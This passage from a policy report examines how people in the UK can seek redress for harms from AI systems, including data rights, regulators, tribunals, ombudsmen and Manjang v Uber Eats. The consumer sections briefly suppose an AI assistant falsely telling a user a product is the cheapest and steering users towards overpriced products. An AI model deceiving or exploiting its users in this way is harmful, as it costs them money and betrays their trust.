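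People have nonetheless used access rights to uncover a good deal. *The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (Lawrence-Archer and Naik, 2024) describes a gambler who used them in 2021 to expose the detailed profile that an online betting platform had built of his behaviour and addiction. It also reports that UK gig workers used data rights to win judgments in 2023 reversing their "robo-firing" (dismissal by an automated system). These cases concerned what a company had done to particular people. To show discrimination against a group, workers would have to make many requests and pool the answers.

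### Delay and the 2025 Act

Getting the data can also take a long time. When an MP asked Lawrence-Archer in May 2023 how long people took to resolve a basic breach of their data rights, he replied that it varied widely but could take up to "10 to 12 months", according to Hansard. This was a practitioner's estimate of the longer cases. Some organisations hand over data quickly, but others argue, and the ICO expects people to complain to the organisation first.

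He expected the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill to make matters worse. It would have let organisations refuse requests that were "vexatious or excessive", a looser test than the existing "manifestly unfounded or excessive". People would then have had to fight one dispute to get their data and another over anything it revealed, which he said would effectively double the process. In their 2024 paper, Lawrence-Archer and Naik predicted that many standard complaints would take 20 months or longer. They pointed out that an employee who wanted to know how her employer was monitoring her might well have changed jobs by then. The time limit for a tribunal claim would normally have passed too.

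The bill fell before the 2024 general election, so the 20 months remained a forecast. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left out the bill's "vexatious or excessive" test, so organisations must still meet the existing, stricter test before they refuse a request. But the Act confirms that they need to make only a reasonable and proportionate search, and it lets them pause the deadline for replying while they wait for clarification they reasonably need. Since June 2026, they have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

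The Act changed the rules on automated decisions more substantially. It revised Article 22, as Stephenson Harwood notes, and since February 2026 the general ban on significant decisions made entirely by machine has applied only to those based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant automated decisions, an organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, have a person intervene and contest the outcome. A mortgage applicant might therefore learn that a machine turned her down and get a person to look again. The Act does not specify how much the lender must reveal about how the machine reached its decision, and it gives her no right to see how other applicants fared.

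### *Manjang v Uber Eats*

Pa Edrissa Manjang's case shows how little a claimant may learn even after years of litigation. Manjang, who is Black, had delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since 2019. To get work, he had to submit photographs of himself to the app's facial recognition checks, and he repeatedly had trouble with them. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform. His solicitors, Bates Wells, say it told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos.

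He brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats asked the tribunal to strike it out. Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* that the judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed that ruling in September 2023. The tribunal had listed the final hearing for November 2024, more than three years after the claim began. The parties settled in March 2024, while the case was still at a preliminary stage.

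Manjang had more help than most claimants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and his union funded the case, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. He knew that a machine had rejected his face, and there was already public research on such systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classified faces by sex, including a product from Microsoft, which also made the software Uber Eats used. Microsoft's product misclassified about 21% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Classifying a face is a different task from matching two photographs, so the study could not prove Manjang's case, but it made his suspicion plausible. A worker with a bad rota may have no comparable research to cite.

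The driver received money in the settlement and went back to work for Uber Eats. According to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Baroness Falkner, then chair of the EHRC, said he should never have had to sue to understand the opaque processes affecting his work. She was particularly concerned that nobody had warned him his account was being deactivated or given him a clear and effective way to challenge the technology.

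Uber Eats did not admit liability, and BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) noted that no tribunal would now test whether the software was racially biased. So the next claimant has no finding to rely on. A year later, an EHRC solicitor still described legal cases about AI as rare in Britain. In *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, Ali-Adib (2025) attributed this partly to how opaque the systems are and to the long international supply chains behind them, and added that a claimant may need a data scientist to analyse the tool.

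## Enforcing a right through regulators, tribunals, courts and ombudsmen

A person with a good claim and the evidence for it still needs somebody with the power to put the harm right. Regulators can make an organisation change its practices, but they seldom get money for the person it harmed. Tribunals, courts and ombudsmen deal with that person's own case, usually long after the event. AWO rated both kinds of protection in its 2023 analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute:

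| Scenario | Would a regulator prevent the harm? | Can people enforce a right to redress in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| AI shift management | Unlikely | Impractical |
| Biometric mortgage assessment | Medium | Practical |
| DWP benefits chatbot | Very unlikely | Practical |

### What the regulators can do

The shift worker depends on the ICO and the EHRC, which each have to oversee the whole economy. AWO thought it unrealistic to expect either to enforce the law thoroughly enough to protect people reliably from AI harms. Both regulators lacked powers, resources and information, and they "have not always made full use of the powers they have".

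The EHRC can investigate an organisation it suspects of discrimination, demand documents, serve a notice requiring changes and ask a court for an injunction. It cannot fine anyone or award compensation. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the EHRC's budget had long stood at £17.1 million. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, and expected only a small cost-of-living increase for the next financial year. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future AI capacity with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had no such discussion with the EHRC.

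The ICO has stronger powers. It can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to compel witnesses to answer questions and to require a technical report at the organisation's expense. A report on the shift tool could show how it treats men and women. William Malcolm, an ICO executive, told the committee that his office had the powers it needed. AWO's complaint about powers is therefore weaker for the ICO than it was in 2023, but its complaint about resources still stands, because Malcolm also said that the ICO has to pick the cases where it can have most impact.

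Neither regulator can veto an AI product before it goes on sale. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data, but Malcolm confirmed that this gives it no right to refuse them.

AWO gave its lowest rating to the DWP chatbot because only the ICO would oversee it, and the ICO takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. Since 2022 the ICO has generally preferred to reprimand public bodies rather than fine them, partly because a fine takes money from public services. AWO thought this arguably weakened public bodies' incentive to comply. Stephenson also named social security as a poorly regulated area. She cited an attempt by HMRC, the tax authority, to use AI to find people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimant had not left permanently. Some might have returned across the Irish land border or never taken their flight.

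The mortgage applicant's regulator is the FCA, which AWO expected to do better because it focuses on one sector and has strong enforcement powers. Consumer groups such as Which? and Citizens Advice can also send the FCA a "super-complaint", a formal complaint about a practice that harms consumers generally. The FCA must reply within 90 days.

### The main routes for individuals

In England and Wales, the routes open to the people in AWO's scenarios, and to consumers, compare as follows:

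| Route | Time limit | Cost to the claimant | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunal, for discrimination at work | Six months, for events since 1 October 2026 | No fee, but she pays any lawyer | Uncapped compensation |
| County court, for discrimination by a service provider | Six months | Court fees and possibly the other side's costs | Uncapped compensation or an injunction |
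| County court, for breach of contract or data protection law | Six years | Court fees and, in larger claims, possibly the other side's costs | Compensation |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Six months from the firm's final response | Free | Binding award, up to more than £400,000 |
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | One year from learning of the problem | Free | Recommendation |

### The worker

Before starting a tribunal claim, the worker must contact Acas, a public body that offers to help the two sides settle. Each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, so losing is unlikely to ruin her, but she usually can't recover her legal costs if she wins. Legal aid rarely covers representation at the hearing. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Manjang could not have afforded his case against Uber Eats without the EHRC's support.

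The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the time limit for most tribunal claims, including discrimination claims, from three months to six. The change, now in force, applies to events on or after 1 October 2026, according to *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), by the Communication Workers Union's Eastern No5 Branch. Leaving aside any extra time for conciliation, a worker who lost shifts on 30 September has until 29 December to claim, while one who lost them a day later has until 31 March 2027. Tribunals can also accept a late discrimination claim if they think it just and equitable. If the discrimination continues over a period, the time limit runs from the end of that period, which should help a worker whose employer applies the same tool every week.

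The extension gives her a better chance of seeing her data before she has to claim, though six months is less than the 10 to 12 months that Lawrence-Archer gave for the slower data disputes. It doesn't shorten the wait for a hearing, which in Manjang's case was due three years after he claimed. Campaigners and advisers at a workshop held by the Ada Lovelace Institute said that underfunding and backlogs in courts and tribunals often make redress inaccessible to the public.

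A successful worker can recover lost earnings and compensation for injury to feelings. For claims brought in the year from April 2025, the guideline awards for injury to feelings ran from £1,200 to £60,700. An employer using an off-the-shelf shift tool might well discriminate indirectly and without intending to. In that case, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards money. Since 2015, tribunals have been able to make recommendations only for the claimant's benefit, so a judge who finds the tool biased can't order the employer to correct it for everyone else on the rota.

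If the worker also wants compensation for misuse of her data, she has to bring that claim in the civil courts, so one bad rota may lead to two sets of proceedings. AWO gave this as a reason for its "impractical" rating. It also noted that the tribunal route depends on having a protected characteristic or the right employment status. The rating seems harsh for a discrimination claimant whose union pays for her case, but fair for most other workers.

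### The mortgage applicant

An applicant who suspects that a lender treated her unfairly complains to the lender first. The lender normally has eight weeks to answer, after which she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. She doesn't need a lawyer, and if she accepts the ombudsman's decision, the lender has to comply.

The ombudsman has two advantages over a court. It decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, so it can uphold a complaint even if the lender broke no law. It can also demand information from the lender, so the applicant doesn't have to prove how the biometric tool works before anyone will look into it. She would still have to suspect that something was wrong before she complained, which AWO thought unlikely.

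Even if she wins, she is more likely to get compensation or a fresh assessment than a mortgage, because the ombudsman is reluctant to replace a lender's commercial judgement with its own. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to narrow the fairness test, so that a firm would count as having acted fairly if it had followed the FCA's relevant rules. If that became law, the outcome could depend on whether the FCA's general lending rules dealt properly with judging borrowers by their faces and voices.

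### The benefits claimant

The DWP claimant can challenge a wrong benefit decision for free by asking the department to reconsider it and then appealing to a tribunal. But if the chatbot wrongly told her that she didn't qualify and she never applied, she has no decision to appeal. If she applies later, the DWP can backdate Universal Credit by only one month, and only for a few listed reasons.

She would then need the department's compensation scheme for maladministration. If it turns her down, she can complain to the Independent Case Examiner, who reviews DWP complaints, and finally ask her MP to refer the case to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. This route is cheap and not very difficult, but AWO's description of it as practical seems too generous. The Ombudsman can only recommend a payment, which she cannot enforce, so she could win her complaint and still get no money. In March 2024 the Ombudsman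 recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women whom the DWP had been too slow to tell about changes to their state pension age. Ministers accepted that there had been maladministration, but in December 2024 they refused to pay.

To argue that the DWP ignored the public sector equality duty, she has to apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. Legal aid may be available, but she would usually get only a new decision about the chatbot.

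### The consumer

Most consumer claims against the provider of an AI assistant would be small. In England and Wales, claims of up to £10,000 normally go through the small claims procedure, which people can use without a lawyer. The parties usually have to try a free mediation session by telephone, and a case that goes to a hearing takes about a year.

Suppose an AI assistant makes bad purchases that cost its user £400. She would pay roughly £110 in court fees, which she would get back if she won. With an even chance of winning, her expected gain is half of £400 less half of £110, or £145, for a year of intermittent work. If she needed a data scientist's report to win, it would cost her another £2,000. The court might not allow the report, and even if it did, she could normally recover no more than £750 of the fee, which would leave her £850 worse off after winning. With a larger claim, she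 could recover more of her costs, but she would risk having to pay the provider's costs if she lost.

Consumers also have private rights against some unfair commercial practices. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the earlier regulations on these practices in April 2025, but kept the private rights in place until ministers write new ones. A consumer who bought something because of a misleading statement or aggressive pressure can cancel within 90 days, or claim a discount or damages. For example, a user who paid an AI assistant's provider for a product may have a claim against the provider if the assistant told her falsely that it was the cheapest available. The rights don't cover misleading omissions, so if the provider only failed to mention its commission, she has to rely on the CMA to act.

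The CMA used to need a court order to enforce consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself whether a trader has broken the law, fine the trader up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. Such an order could help thousands of people who would never have sued, but consumers can't make the CMA take up a case. In November 2025 it opened its first investigations under the new powers, into eight companies, including ticket sellers, driving schools and a gym chain. The investigations concerned hidden fees and high-pressure selling, and none was about an AI product.

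### Harm that nobody reports

All these individual routes depend on someone knowing that something went wrong. Smakman objects that this places too much of the burden on users of AI assistants, who may trust the product too much to check it. A user who compares her assistant's investment advice with another source may discover a loss and complain, while one who stopped checking a year ago has probably lost more and is less likely to find out. Complaints may therefore come mainly from people who were suspicious enough to limit the damage, and a regulator that relies on complaints will underestimate the harm.

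Even users who notice may not think it worth acting. If an assistant steers 100,000 people towards products that cost them £30 too much, they lose £3 million in total, but hardly anyone will go to court over £30.

*Lloyd v Google* (2021) shows how hard it is to bring a single claim for all of them. Richard Lloyd, a former director of Which?, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. Court rules allow one person to represent everyone with the "same interest" without signing them up. Lloyd sought the same sum for each user and suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total.

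The Supreme Court stopped the claim, holding that the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, allowed compensation only for financial loss or distress, not for loss of control over data alone. A court would also have had to examine how Google had used each person's data, because it had tracked some people much more than others. Lord Leggatt suggested that a representative could first ask for a declaration that a company broke the law, leaving individuals to claim damages afterwards. Lloyd had not done this because a declaration brings in no money to repay the case's funder.

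The UK GDPR has replaced the Data Protection Act 1998 and expressly allows compensation for non-financial harm, but courts still have to assess what happened to each person. In 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a representative claim for misuse of private information against Google and its AI company DeepMind. The claim was brought on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose medical records an NHS trust had shared with DeepMind, and it failed because the patients' circumstances differed.

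People can still sue together if each of them signs up, as tens of thousands of supermarket workers have done over equal pay. This suits a workforce with a union better than the scattered users of an app. Competition law allows claims on behalf of everyone affected unless they opt out, but consumer law does not.

### Claims by representative bodies

Lawrence-Archer and Naik proposed in 2024 that representative bodies should be able to bring claims and super-complaints for people whose data rights an organisation has breached, to improve poor compliance with the law. A charity or union can already act for people who authorise it. The proposal would matter most if it let such bodies act without first finding people to authorise them, because many people harmed by an opaque system don't know they have been harmed.

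They proposed this only for data protection law. Consumer groups can already send super-complaints to the CMA and the FCA, but equality law has nothing similar, and the shift worker might benefit from it as much as anyone. A super-complaint could make the EHRC answer publicly by a fixed date, although a regulator with a frozen budget might answer only that it could not afford to investigate. For representative claims, Parliament would need to allow standard awards as well as change who can sue. Otherwise a charity would face the problem of individual assessment that defeated Lloyd.

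Ministers considered representative data protection claims in 2021 and decided against them. They thought people already had adequate routes to redress, and worried about the cost of extra litigation to organisations and the burden on the courts and the ICO. The first reason is hard to reconcile with AWO's findings. The second is stronger, because a company that has done nothing wrong may still settle a claim from millions of people in case it loses. Judges could reduce this risk by checking each claim before it proceeds, as the Competition Appeal Tribunal does.

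### An AI ombudsman

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that the government explore an AI ombudsman, starting with a pilot. People harmed by AI as citizens, consumers or workers could all go to one place, without having to work out which law applied. The ombudsman would try to resolve complaints, send people to the right regulator when it couldn't, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. The institute noted that businesses were getting a compliance advice service from several regulators, but nobody had proposed an equivalent for the public.

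This would help the shift worker most, since she has no free ombudsman. The new body might even uphold a complaint about a rota that was equally bad for everyone, if Parliament let that body decide what was fair and reasonable, as the Financial Ombudsman does.

A serious objection is that the proposed ombudsman would duplicate existing bodies. Mortgage applicants and benefits claimants already have ombudsmen, and many disputes involve AI only in part, so people could waste months arguing about which body should hear a case. In the 2023 white paper, ministers rejected a new AI regulator because they expected it to cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators. The institute answered that the ombudsman would work closely with existing bodies and fill gaps where no formal route existed.

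The institute called the cost of a pilot relatively modest, but a permanent service would need a source of income. Financial firms pay for their ombudsman through levies and case fees, which is possible because the FCA knows who they are. Nobody keeps a comparable register of organisations that use AI. The institute also wanted the ombudsman to represent the individual, which is hard to combine with judging a dispute fairly. A free advice service and a separate, neutral ombudsman might work better.

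The government has not set up such a body. After the 2025 analysis of AI assistants, Wiggin reported that the institute planned to work with others on concrete proposals.

### Parliament's inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights spent more than a year examining how well UK law protects people from AI. When the three regulators appeared before it in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked why AI should not have its own regulator, as medicines do. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, replied that people disagree about whether AI resembles medicines or a general technology such as electricity, which is not regulated in the same direct way. He wanted any central body to leave matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. Stephenson said that the government should first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and cooperate. The comparison with medicines fits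 the biometric mortgage tool better than an assistant with many uses, because the tool has one purpose that a regulator could test.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which announced its September report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the lack of effective ways to challenge AI decisions endangered the right to a remedy. It called for the creation of a single, independent AI regulator to take up concerns from the public, monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). These powers would fill the gap that the ICO and EHRC described. The announcement is less specific about individual redress. It describes a central point of contact for raising concerns, which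 may fall well short of an ombudsman who can award compensation.

Ministers had until 14 November 2026 to respond. Business Quarter reported a reply on 20 November, but ten campaigners and academics complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, that the government had still not responded. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed "with no commitments". The sources disagree about whether the government replied, but it has not agreed to create the regulator.
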